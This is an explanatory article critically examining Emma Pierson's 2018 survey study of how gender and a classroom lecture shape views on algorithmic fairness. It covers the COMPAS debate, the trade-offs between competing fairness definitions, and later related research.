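# Emma Pierson's survey study of how demographics and discussion shape views on algorithmic fairness

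## What the study asked, and of whom

"Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness" is a short March 2018 paper by Emma Pierson, then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University and later, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an assistant professor at Berkeley. Pierson surveyed three groups of people about what a fair algorithm should do. Women were less willing than men to let a course-recommendation program use gender if this made it less likely to recommend science courses to women. Students in two computer science classes changed some of their views after a lecture and a discussion, though most changed only slightly and differences between men and women remained. Pierson concluded that a more diverse group of people should make decisions about algorithms.

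The study concerns algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or which course would suit a student. These programs use features, or pieces of information about a person, such as age, gender or prior arrests. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study the resulting disparities, which are differences between groups in what a program predicts or recommends, or in how often it errs. The simplest remedy is blinding, which means leaving a sensitive feature such as gender or race out of the program. Pierson calls the idea that this makes a program fair "fairness through blindness". The best-known dispute in the field is about a program that already left out race.

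### COMPAS and the two meanings of "fair"

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by Northpointe, that scores from 1 to 10 how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding whom to release before trial. The dispute began in May 2016, when the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*. Its reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in the county and checked who faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

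ProPublica's technical companion piece, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gives the error rates. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who had received a medium or high score, was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who had received a low score, was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

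Pierson misstates one of ProPublica's findings about COMPAS. She writes that the tool had lower false negative rates for white defendants, but ProPublica reported much higher ones. Since false positive rates were also lower for white defendants, her version would mean that COMPAS made both kinds of error less often for them. ProPublica found that COMPAS more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk.

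Northpointe answered that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race, which was true, or very nearly so. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), a *Washington Post* article by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, reported that among defendants with a score of seven, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica treated the disagreement as one of standpoint. A judge, the product's customer, wants scores that are informative and equally accurate for both races, but a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal sees the tool differently.

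A hypothetical example shows how both sides' figures could be right. There are two groups of 100 defendants, and 40 people reoffend in group A and 30 in group B. A tool rates each defendant as high or low risk. It is equally reliable for both groups, since in each group 60% of the defendants rated high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 25 |
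| High scorers who reoffend | 30 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Low scores | 50 | 75 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 10 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to get a high score. This gap comes from the groups' different reoffending rates, not from bad design. A score has to indicate the same risk in both groups, and more of group A reoffends, so more of group A must score high. Four in ten high scorers never reoffend, so group A also has more false positives, spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

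Suppose the designers try to close the gap by moving 25 of group A's high scorers, picked at random, into the low category. About ten of them would not reoffend, so the false positive rate in group A falls to 10 of 60, or 17%, close to group B's 14%. But the other 15 do reoffend, so low scorers in group A now have a 33% chance of reoffending, compared with 20% in group B. A judge who knows this has a reason to treat low scorers from the two groups differently, which equal reliability was supposed to prevent.

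Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the constraint into one equation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *PPV* is the share of its high scorers who reoffend, and *FPR* and *FNR* are its false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different *p*, they cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Consistent with the equation, the attempted repair above left *PPV* at 60% in both groups and brought the false positive rates together, but raised group A's false negative rate from 25% to 62.5%. In the Broward County data, *p* was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

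Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores of any kind. They considered three conditions: scores match the true rate of reoffending within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate. A similar result holds if the conditions only need to be met approximately. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

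According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in the Broward County data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so it doesn't settle the dispute. A more serious problem, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised in the *Post*, is that "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing, and choosing a different definition of fairness won't remove it.

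### What a choice of definition costs

Pierson had worked on this conflict before running any survey about it. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much less violent crime a court in Broward County would prevent if it had to satisfy various definitions of fairness. They imagined a court that detains 30% of defendants and wants to prevent as much violent crime as it can. With no fairness requirement, the best rule is a single risk threshold for everybody. That rule detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who would not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

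They estimated that requiring equal detention rates for Black and white defendants would increase violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and that 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the court would otherwise have released. Requiring equal false positive rates would increase violent crime by 7%. A weaker requirement, equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, would increase it by 4%. To meet any of these requirements with the smallest increase in violent crime, the court would have to apply different risk thresholds to the two groups, so it would no longer hold everyone to the same standard.

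Leaving race out of the model does not solve the problem. COMPAS did not use race as an input, but Black defendants in the county were more likely to have prior arrests, and prior arrests predict new ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also built their own risk model without race and found that adding race did not make it more accurate.

A court can use estimates like these to compare the consequences of each option, but someone still has to decide whether equal detention rates justify 9% more violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend any way of settling such conflicts, and Chouldechova wrote that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Reasonable people may decide such questions differently.

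### The question Pierson put

Pierson used surveys to study whether disagreements about the values involved follow demographic lines and whether discussion reduces them. The demographic question matters in practice because computer scientists are not a representative sample of the public. If men and women tend to want different things from an algorithm, and most of its designers are men, they may build in choices that the population would not make. The effect of discussion matters because a disagreement is less worrying if an hour's talk can resolve it.

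During the same period, other researchers were studying why people disagree, and they reached a different kind of explanation. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) surveyed people about which features a program may fairly use to predict crime. Respondents differed mainly in their beliefs about a feature, such as whether it causes crime or results from belonging to a particular group. Those who agreed on these points tended to reach the same moral judgment. Demographics could still matter, because men and women might hold different beliefs about, say, why fewer women take science courses. But the finding makes it harder to interpret a gender difference in answers as a difference in values. It also gives some reason to expect discussion to help, since evidence can correct a belief about causes.

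### Two versions of the paper

Pierson posted the first version on the preprint server arXiv on 25 December 2017, under the title "Gender differences in beliefs about algorithmic fairness". It was the written form of a talk at AlterConf 2017, part of a conference series on diversity in the technology and games industries. This version covered two surveys, neither involving students. Pierson left the question of whether people's views converge after debate for future work.

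The second version appeared on 5 March 2018 under the paper's present title. Pierson added a survey of students before and after a class on algorithmic fairness. The December version is only about gender and does not cover the effects of discussion.

The paper seems never to have been published in a journal or conference proceedings. dblp's *Emma Pierson*, a bibliography page last updated in February 2026, lists it only as a preprint, still under its old title. Three of the four other 2017 preprints on that page also have a conference version. The bibliography could have missed a published version, but there is no sign that referees ever reviewed the statistics.

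### The questions and the three samples

The full survey had four questions, and people answered each on a scale from 1 to 7. The question that matters most for what follows was whether a program that recommends courses to students should use gender, if doing so would make it more accurate but less likely to recommend science classes to women. The survey also covered the importance of transparency and the choice between algorithms and judges in criminal justice. The students had one extra question, on whether COMPAS is fair.

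The course question is simpler than the conflict that motivates the paper. It involves only a tradeoff between accuracy and disparity, with no error rates or competing definitions of reliability. Ignoring gender also means a smaller disparity in this case, so someone who objects to any use of gender on principle and someone who only wants more women in science would both answer no, and their answers would not reveal which reason they had.

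| Sample | Men | Women | Total | What they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 91 | 72 | 163 | All four questions, once |
| Google | 291 | 282 | 573 | The course question, once |
| Class | 65 | 22 | 87 | All four and the COMPAS question, before and after a lecture and discussion |

Pierson recruited the social media sample through social media and email lists. These respondents chose to take part, and they were probably closer to her own circles than to the general public. The Google sample is a check on this. Google Consumer Surveys questioned visitors to ordinary websites, who answered to get access to an article or other content. The format allowed little more than a question or two, so Pierson asked only the course question. The Google sample had more than three times as many people as the social media sample, and almost as many women as men.

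The class sample came from two undergraduate computer science classes. It is the only one of the three in which the same people answered twice, so only it provides evidence about the effect of discussion. It is also the smallest, and only a quarter of it is female. With 22 women to compare with 65 men, the margin of error on a difference between the sexes is roughly three times as wide as in the Google sample, assuming that answers vary about as much in both.

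Pierson states two limits. The surveys reached too few Black, Hispanic and non-binary people to analyse their answers separately. The "demographics" in the title therefore mostly refers to differences between men and women, although the COMPAS dispute was about race. The second limit is that a single scale from 1 to 7 can't capture the several dimensions of people's opinions on these questions. A 4 on the course question might come from a student who sees strong arguments on both sides, or from one who has never thought about it.

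## The difference between men's and women's answers

In every sample Pierson surveyed, men were more willing than women to let the course program use gender. The table gives the average answers on the scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more agreement. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if men and women did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below .05.

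| Question | Sample | Men | Women | p below .05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use gender to recommend courses, even if women get fewer science recommendations | Social media | 2.9 | 1.7 | Yes |
| | Google | 3.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| | Class, before | 2.1 | 1.4 | Yes |
| | Class, after | 2.5 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Reduce racial disparities in crime prediction at the expense of accuracy | Social media | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
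| | Class, before | 4.4 | 5.3 | Yes |
| | Class, after | 4.4 | 5.0 | No |
| Use algorithms in criminal justice, as opposed to human judges | Social media | 4.2 | 3.7 | No (.056) |
| Let companies keep criminal justice algorithms secret | Social media | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |

Every mean on the course question is below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so men on average also opposed using gender, but less strongly than women. On the question about racial disparities, women leaned towards reducing them, while men in the social media sample were almost exactly neutral. Men in that sample were also somewhat more favourable than women to algorithms over judges, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Men and women were equally opposed to secrecy.

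In the Google sample, 41% of men and 29% of women answered 4 or above on the course question. The odds of such an answer were 41 to 59 for men (0.69) and 29 to 71 for women (0.41). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio of 1.7 that Pierson reports. However, most men (59%) and most women (71%) answered 3 or below.

The differences between the samples are also as large as those between men and women. Before their class, male computer science students (mean 2.1) were less willing to use gender than women in the Google sample (mean 2.5).

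### How large the gap is

A gap of one point means more when most people give similar answers than when answers range widely. The standardised effect size, *d*, allows for this by dividing the difference between two means by the typical spread of answers. Pierson compared the means with t-tests, so *d* can be recovered from each p-value and the numbers of men and women:

$$d = t\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{men}} + \frac{1}{n_{women}}}$$

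On the course question, the difference between men's and women's answers had an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of about 0.67 in the social media sample (95% confidence interval about 0.35 to 1.0), about 0.24 in the Google sample (0.1 to 0.4) and about 0.6 in the class sample before the lecture (0.1 to 1.1). By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the class result is compatible with anything from a trivial gap to a very large one. These effect sizes and intervals are calculated here and do not appear in the paper. For the social media sample, the p-value of .000033 corresponds to a *t* of about 4.3, which with 91 men and 72 women gives the *d* of about 0.67.

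Pierson found no significant association between people's academic background and any of their answers. The social media sample had 49 people from computer science, 37 from other sciences or mathematics and 77 from the humanities. Only 29% of the computer scientists were women, compared with about half of each other group, so she checked whether differences between fields explained the gender gap. The gap remained significant when she controlled for profession.

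The study detected no effect of academic background, but it could easily have missed a small or even moderate one. If computer scientists and humanities people really differed by 0.24, as men and women did in the Google sample, a comparison of 49 people with 77 would detect the difference only about one time in four.

### Why the Google gap is smaller

The gap on the course question was 1.15 points in the social media sample and 0.5 in the Google sample. Pierson suggests that Google's respondents were more likely to be in a hurry or to misunderstand the question, which would add noise. This is plausible. Santoso, Stein and Stevenson, in *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys* (2016), repeated four well-known survey experiments on the platform. All the effects were in the expected direction, but most were smaller than in earlier studies, and the effect shrank most for the most complicated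 question.

One of these experiments compared support for spending on "welfare" with support for "assistance to the poor". Immediately afterwards, Santoso and colleagues asked people which policy area the question had been about, and roughly three quarters answered correctly. The difference in wording moved answers by 28 percentage points among people who passed this check, 12 among those who failed, and 24 overall, so inattention reduced the measured effect by about a seventh. Inattention may have reduced the effect of the course question more, because that question is harder to take in, but hurried reading alone seems unlikely to explain a loss of more than half.

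Another likely source of error is that some of the "men" were women and vice versa. Google infers the gender of people on its partner websites from their browsing and asks for it only in a separate phone app (*How Google Surveys Works*, 2018). Since Pierson put a single question to website visitors, she almost certainly relied on the inferred gender. Google can misclassify people who share a computer, for example, according to its help page *Inferred demographics*.

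Pew Research Center (2012) checked Google's gender inferences by asking people their gender. Of those Google classed as men, 79% said they were male, and of those it classed as women, 72% said they were female. At those error rates, the share of men differs between the two groups by 51 percentage points (79% versus 28%), instead of the 100 that correct labels would give. The measured gap between men's and women's answers would therefore be about half the true gap.

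Mislabelling and inattention together could account for the whole discrepancy. Suppose the public held the same views as the social media sample, with means of 2.87 for men and 1.72 for women. Mislabelling at Pew's rate would change these to 2.63 and 2.04. If a quarter of respondents then clicked at random, with an average answer of 4, the means would become 2.97 and 2.53. Pierson's actual means were 3.0 and 2.5. Random clicking alone fits much worse. To narrow the gap between men and women to 0.5, more than half of respondents would have to click at random, which would raise the means to about 3.5 and 3.0.

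The fit is surprisingly close given such rough assumptions, and the correction may be too large. *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings* (2018) compared Google's inferences with the answers of 501 people and found that when Google made an inference, it was typically correct. Pew's results also suggest that less of the gap is lost in practice. When asked whether they would prefer a smaller government, men and women differed by 16 points in Pew's telephone survey and by 11 in Google's, about two thirds as much.

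Alternatively, the social media gap may be the unusual one, because people chose to answer that survey and women who care about the shortage of women in science may have been especially keen to do so. The data cannot distinguish this explanation from measurement error. The Google figure is the safer estimate of the gap among the general public, though it is probably somewhat too low.

### How well the results stand up

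Pierson's table lists 15 comparisons between men and women: four from social media, one from Google and five from each of the two class surveys. If men and women did not differ on any of them, and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p-value below .05 by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%.

The Bonferroni correction is a strict remedy that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives .05/15, or .0033. Only two results meet this threshold, both from the social media sample: the course question and the question about racial disparities (p = .00042). The class results do not meet it, and the Google result narrowly misses it.

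The Google result needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Pierson ran the Google survey to check a difference she had already found, so she had one question and one expected direction before the answers came in. The result easily passes the ordinary significance threshold. It is the best evidence in the paper for a gender gap, because a chance finding among self-selected respondents would have been unlikely to reappear among several hundred strangers.

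The Google survey did not test the gap between men's and women's answers about racial disparities. Pierson left that question out because it took too much space to explain and she wasn't confident that people would understand it. Outside the social media sample, the only evidence for the gap comes from the class, where the gap was significant before the lecture but not afterwards.

The two class surveys should count as one piece of evidence because they cover the same 87 people, and a student who strongly opposed using gender before the class probably still opposed it after an hour's discussion. The two significant gaps on the course question are therefore much weaker evidence than gaps in two separate groups of students would be.

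None of these tests can explain why men and women differed. Pierson asked for gender, race and academic field but not for political views, an obvious possible explanation. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), asked people which features police and courts could fairly use in predictions. Men and women gave similar answers, but very liberal and very conservative respondents differed greatly. If the women in Pierson's samples were more liberal than the men, political views may account for some of the gender gap she found.

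### What the course question measures

In the course question, using gender both improves accuracy and leaves women worse off. Varying these three factors one at a time would distinguish objections to using gender from objections to the loss for women.

Suppose the program uses gender and becomes more accurate, but recommends science to women as often as before. For example, it might use gender only to choose between two history courses. Someone concerned about women's access to science would have no reason to object, but someone who thinks a program should never treat a student differently for being a woman still would.

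Suppose the designers delete gender but keep a student's earlier courses and school clubs. If fewer women took physics at school, the program can still steer women away from science, perhaps nearly as strongly as before. In *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024) call such features "redundant encodings" of the omitted trait. Removing gender satisfies the person who opposed using it, but the person worried about women in science still has the same complaint. The same problem arises with COMPAS, which did not use race.

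Finally, suppose that women with middling school grades in mathematics do better in university science than men with the same grades. A program that uses gender can then recommend science to more of these women than a program that ignores it, which would underestimate them. Anyone who opposed the original program because it kept women out of science has a reason to support this one. Someone who objects to any use of gender must still reject it, even though fewer of these women would then be recommended science.

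| Program | Opponent of using gender | Opponent of steering women away from science |
|---|---|---|
| Pierson's: uses gender, women lose | Objects | Objects |
| Uses gender, no loss for women | Objects | Does not object |
| Leaves gender out, women still lose | Does not object | Objects |
| Uses gender, women gain | Objects | Supports it |

These two people give the same answer to Pierson's question but would disagree about each of the other programs. A third kind of critic might want to know what the program predicts before accepting its greater accuracy as a benefit. If "accurate" means that the program correctly predicts which courses students will choose, it will learn whatever now discourages women from science and repeat it as advice.

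Some respondents do object to gender as an input, whatever its effects, at least in criminal justice. In *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 100 online workers whether a program predicting reoffending could fairly use various features. For gender, 26% said yes, and 24% did if using it made Black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk. The share rose to 55% if gender made the prediction more accurate, but the other 45% still thought its use unfair.

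In the December version of her paper, Pierson cited this study as consistent with her own finding of a gender difference, but the two agree only weakly. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues described men's and women's judgments as generally similar, and the small difference in their views on using gender as a feature was in the opposite direction, with 61% of women and 50% of men thinking it fair if it improved accuracy. With 46 women and 54 men, that difference could easily be due to chance. It would also make sense if women answered the course question mainly with the loss for women in mind, because women generally reoffend less than men with similar records, and a program that considers gender would tend to give them lower risk scores.

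Answers to Pierson's question about racial disparities also suggest that women care about unequal outcomes. The question isn't about using gender as an input, yet women gave more weight than men to reducing a disparity and less to accuracy. A general dislike of using sensitive features can't easily explain this, since applying different thresholds by race is often the way to reduce racial disparities with the least loss of accuracy. But when Morse and colleagues told people that a hiring program ignored traits such as gender and race, only women and nonbinary respondents rated it significantly fairer, which suggests that the input matters to women as well. Pierson could have separated the two motives by asking a random half of the Google sample about a program that left gender out and still recommended less science to women.

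## What changed after a lecture and discussion

People might disagree about fairness only because they have not thought much about it, in which case an hour of teaching could bring their views closer together. Pierson tested this with the class sample, 87 students from two classes on the ethical and social side of computing. Most came from the larger class, and 61 were computer scientists.

The students read ProPublica's *Machine Bias* before class, then took the survey. Pierson lectured for an hour on algorithmic fairness, with time for questions and discussion, and the students answered the same survey questions again. Each student had made up an ID so that Pierson could match the two sets of answers.

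The overall means below are averages of the published means for men and women, weighted by the number of each in the class. They do not appear in Pierson's paper.

| Question | Overall mean before | Overall mean after | Men minus women, before | Men minus women, after | Significant overall change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use algorithms, as opposed to judges | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Let companies keep algorithms secret | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
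| Use gender to recommend courses | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Reduce racial disparities at the expense of accuracy | 4.6 | 4.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | No |
| COMPAS is unfair | 5.4 | 5.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | No |

Views shifted most on algorithms and judges, with the average student moving from mild opposition to mild support. Pierson had argued that judges have the same faults as algorithms and also make worse and less consistent predictions. Students also became more opposed to secrecy, and several commented that they now accepted algorithms in criminal justice as long as they were transparent.

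The rise on the course question surprised Pierson. She suggests it came partly from her lecture, which criticized "fairness through blindness" because other features can stand in for gender. Most students still opposed using gender.

When Pierson asked the students whether their views had changed, 74% said at least one had changed slightly, 17% said one had changed significantly, and 1%, a single student, said one had changed totally. The other 8% reported no change. The figures cover all the topics together, so a student whose view changed slightly on secrecy alone would count among the 74%.

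### Whether the lecture caused the change

Pierson had no comparison group of students who took the survey twice without hearing the lecture. This matters because people often answer differently the second time even when nobody has tried to persuade them. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured how often this happens. They analysed two large online forums held with Meta, where organisers randomly assigned people either to discuss the issues in small groups or only to fill in the surveys. The 2023 forum, on generative AI, had 1,529 people in the discussions and 1,094 in the comparison group.

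Goyal and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is the share of participant pairs who keep their order, from less to more favourable, minus the share who swap places. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.385 for people who only took the surveys and 0.327 for those who also deliberated. About 31% of pairs therefore swapped places without any discussion and 34% with it, so most of the swapping would have happened anyway.

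Students' answers can change at random, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the lecture persuaded that student. The shifts in the class averages are stronger evidence, because random changes tend to cancel out and are very unlikely to move the mean of 87 people by a full point.

Other influences would shift all the students' answers in the same direction. Pierson was both lecturer and researcher, and she gave the second survey immediately afterward, so students could repeat what they had just heard or give the answers they thought she wanted. The course question is some evidence that they weren't trying to please her, since their answers moved in a direction she had not expected. Nobody knows whether any of the changes lasted.

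The students also took the first survey after being assigned an article that strongly criticised COMPAS, a risk algorithm. Their mean on algorithms and judges was then 3.4, compared with about 4.0 in the social media sample, which had no assigned reading. If the article had caused that gap, more than half of the later rise would only have returned the students to their original level of support. One student called the article "very one sided" and the lecture a "helpful counterpoint". But if the lecture had mainly undone the article's influence, one would expect a large change in the mean on COMPAS, which moved by only about 0.2.

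Pierson's design also cannot separate the effect of the lecture from that of the discussion, although her title credits discussion. Listening alone may have changed participants' views. In a third forum, held with American colleges in 2021, Goyal and colleagues found that groups tended to move towards the position that speakers had supported, as did participants who had said nothing on the topic. That forum also had no comparison group, and the briefing materials may have already persuaded people of the positions they supported in discussion.

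More recent classroom studies have much the same weakness, and most of them don't measure how students choose between conflicting aims. Haughey, Mann and Oca (2026), in *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study*, surveyed 37 students before and after a single session on a biased hiring program. Agreement with "I understand what bias in machine learning means" rose from 3.3 to 4.5 out of 5. Students in the pilot of *The AI Policy Module* (2025) reported more concern about AI's ethical impacts and more confidence in discussing regulation. Students can become more confident or concerned without changing their views on whether equality should take priority over accuracy.

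Opinions changed less over a longer course. In *Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula*, Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari (2025) added ethics to the lectures, homework and project of a semester-long machine learning course. In the first and last weeks, 33 students rated 28 statements, such as that humans should have the final say over an AI's decisions. None of the four attitude scores built from these ratings changed significantly. The students' essays about ethical dilemmas became somewhat more developed, with average depth rising from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3. The study may have been too small to detect a modest change in attitudes, but its result is a reason not to assume that Pierson's students would have given the same answers at the end of term.

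### Facts and values

Pierson spent much of the lecture on the conflict between definitions of fairness, so she was surprised that views on COMPAS barely changed. She suggests that it may be easier to change people's minds about objective matters, such as whether algorithms predict better than judges, than about which definition of fairness is best.

Pierson did not test this directly, because her survey had no purely factual question. She asked students whether courts *should* use algorithms, and both times the question mentioned evidence of greater accuracy. The lecture may have made that claim more believable, but she did not measure whether students believed it. The answers on secrecy don't fit her suggestion well. Whether a company may keep its algorithm secret is largely a question of values, yet opinion moved by 0.6 points after Pierson presented transparency as a principle that academics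 broadly agreed on.

An experiment by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, gives a better idea of how facts can affect people's views. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 Americans, and then 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, about tools that assess defendants awaiting trial. Some respondents chose between a tool that was blind to race and one that used it, and the others made the same choice about gender. Before choosing, a randomly selected group read a short passage summarising an argument against blinding.

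According to the passage on race, police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go for the same violations. Three earlier arrests are therefore a weaker sign of danger in a Black defendant, and a tool that ignores race will overestimate the risk he poses. The passage on gender contained a similar argument about women, who are less likely than men to commit violent crimes.

Among members of the public who read no passage, 90% preferred the race-blind tool (76% strongly) and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. Nyarko and colleagues scored answers from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other tool), so the average for race works out to about −2.2. Among people who had read the passage, the average was close to 0, meaning no preference. The effects were similar in size among computer scientists and lawyers.

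The evidence is much stronger for race (p < .001) than for gender (p = .048). Most of the public sample took part in other versions of the experiment, so this comparison includes only 126 people who read nothing and 120 who read a passage, or about 60 in each group once race and gender are separated. The passage was also as one-sided as the article Pierson assigned, and respondents gave their opinions right after reading it. But respondents were randomly assigned to read it or not, so the difference between the groups can be attributed to the passage, a causal conclusion that Pierson's class can't support.

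Another part of the experiment suggests why the passage worked. Nyarko and colleagues showed 613 people how many Black and white defendants, or how many women and men, each tool would release. The blind tool always released half of each group, while the shares released by the other tool varied. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. When using race meant releasing fewer Black defendants, people answered almost exactly like those who had no information. Many people seem to assume that a program that uses race will treat Black defendants more harshly, and to object to it for that reason.

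An objection that sounds like a moral principle can thus depend on a belief about consequences, and a new fact can weaken it. Nyarko and colleagues also asked people whether they opposed such tools because classifying people by race or gender is wrong, or because it could harm Black or female defendants. The passage affected both groups, but it had a larger effect on those who cited harm.

This suggests a different explanation of Pierson's results. Whether students changed their answers may have depended on whether the lecture gave them a factual reason to. The mathematical conflict between definitions doesn't give them one for COMPAS, because a student who cares most about false positives can accept the proof and still think the tool unfair. On the question about racial disparities, students had already read that removing the disparities would reduce accuracy, so the lecture had little to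 add, and the mean stayed at 4.6.

This explanation fits the course question less well. Nyarko and colleagues told people that using race or gender could help the disadvantaged group, whereas Pierson specified that using gender would give women fewer science recommendations. Her students' greater willingness to use gender therefore can't come from learning that women would benefit. They may have concluded that leaving gender out achieves too little to justify the loss of accuracy.

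Facts can also change what people consider equal treatment. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through technical mailing lists, to rate cancer-detection programs for two racial groups. Without information about how well separate models worked for each group, participants preferred a program that was equally accurate for both. When they learned that a separate model was less accurate for one group, they tended to rate a program as fairer if it kept this difference.

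Information can also lower support for an algorithm. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of 4,378 American parents how a school district should allocate a limited number of tutors. Each parent compared a predictive algorithm with one of four alternatives: a counsellor's judgment, parents' requests, a simple rule or a weighted lottery. Overall, 63% thought the algorithm was fairer.

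Johnson and Zhang then told all the parents about a flaw in the algorithm. It had no test scores or grades from students' previous districts, so it wrongly rated children who had moved often as having little need of a tutor. Many of these children came from lower-income families. After reading this, 43% of parents recommended using the algorithm. Of those who had thought it fairer, 37% now recommended against it. The 20-point fall is only a rough measure of the effect of learning about the flaw, because this step had no comparison group and the question had changed from which method was fairer to which one the district should use.

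Pierson concedes that the effect of a class will depend on the focus of the lecture, and these experiments suggest that this limits her findings considerably. A lecturer who explains how blinding an algorithm to race can harm Black defendants will probably increase support for using race, and one who focuses on missing school records will probably make students more suspicious of algorithms. Pierson showed that opinions can change after a class, but the direction of the change in her study is weak evidence of what informed people in general would think.

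### Changing views without agreeing

Students' answers to the course question were more spread out after the lecture, and their answers on COMPAS were slightly more spread out too. People can change their minds without moving closer together. If ten students all answer 1 and a good argument persuades five of them to answer 3, the class now disagrees even though half of it has learned something. Something like this seems to have happened on the course question.

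In both cases the class started out fairly united, and the average then moved towards the middle of the scale. On the course question, a starting mean of 1.9 implies that more than half the students had answered 1 or 2. They had little room to become more opposed, so if the lecture made some of them less certain, both the average and the spread would rise. Pierson similarly reads the result as a possible sign that students had come to appreciate the difficulties. One student commented that algorithmic fairness was "much harder than I anticipated".

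The gap between men and women on the course question grew from 0.7 to 0.9 points. Pierson rounded the means to one decimal place, and rounding alone could produce that increase, so it is not good evidence that the lecture divided them further. On racial disparities, the gap narrowed from 0.9 to 0.6 because women moved slightly towards favoring accuracy while men's views stayed the same. With only 22 women in the sample, neither change means much, but the lecture didn't remove the disagreement.

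The growing spread is unlikely to come from taking a survey twice, judging by the forums that Goyal and colleagues studied. Among people who only took the surveys, opinions nearly always drew slightly closer together. In the 2022 forum on rules for virtual worlds, their answers spread out on 2 of 71 questions, compared with 28 among those who deliberated. In the 2023 forum on generative AI, however, deliberators' opinions converged on 40 of 44 questions, typically by more than the opinions of those who only took the surveys.

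The news about the algorithm's flaw probably widened an existing division among the parents in Johnson and Zhang's survey. Parents with no more than a high school education had already been less likely than college graduates to prefer the algorithm to a counsellor's judgment or parents' requests. After the news, the parents closest to the children the algorithm failed reacted most strongly. Among parents who had thought the algorithm fairer, about 44% of the less educated turned against it, compared with 34% of the graduates. Parents with incomes under $30,000 were also more likely to turn against it than those with incomes above $100,000.

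People can also reach an agreement without changing their views. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people with no background in AI to choose a fairness measure for a credit-rating program, first alone and then in three teams. In one team, every member explained a preferred measure and nobody changed their mind. The team then tried voting, which also failed because members would accept only a unanimous result.

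The team then agreed to combine measures. Among applicants in similar circumstances, the program should first give good ratings at equal rates to different groups, such as men and women. It should then pass two checks on individuals: changing only a trait such as gender should not change a person's rating, and similar people should get similar ratings. The other two teams also settled on combinations. The eighteen volunteers had nothing at stake, so they may have found compromise easier than a court or a company would, and combining measures avoids a choice between them only as long as a program can satisfy them all. Still, the teams reached a decision, which Pierson never asked her students to do.

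## Whether the findings support more diverse designers

Pierson ends her paper by arguing that the people who design algorithms should be more representative of the population. Her argument has four premises:

1. Views about what a fair algorithm should do vary with demographic traits such as gender.
2. Algorithm designers are demographically unlike the population.
3. Designers' own views affect what they build.
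4. Algorithms should serve the will of the whole population.

Her surveys are evidence for the first premise, and few people dispute the second. She relies on earlier writers for the third, and the fourth is a political judgment.

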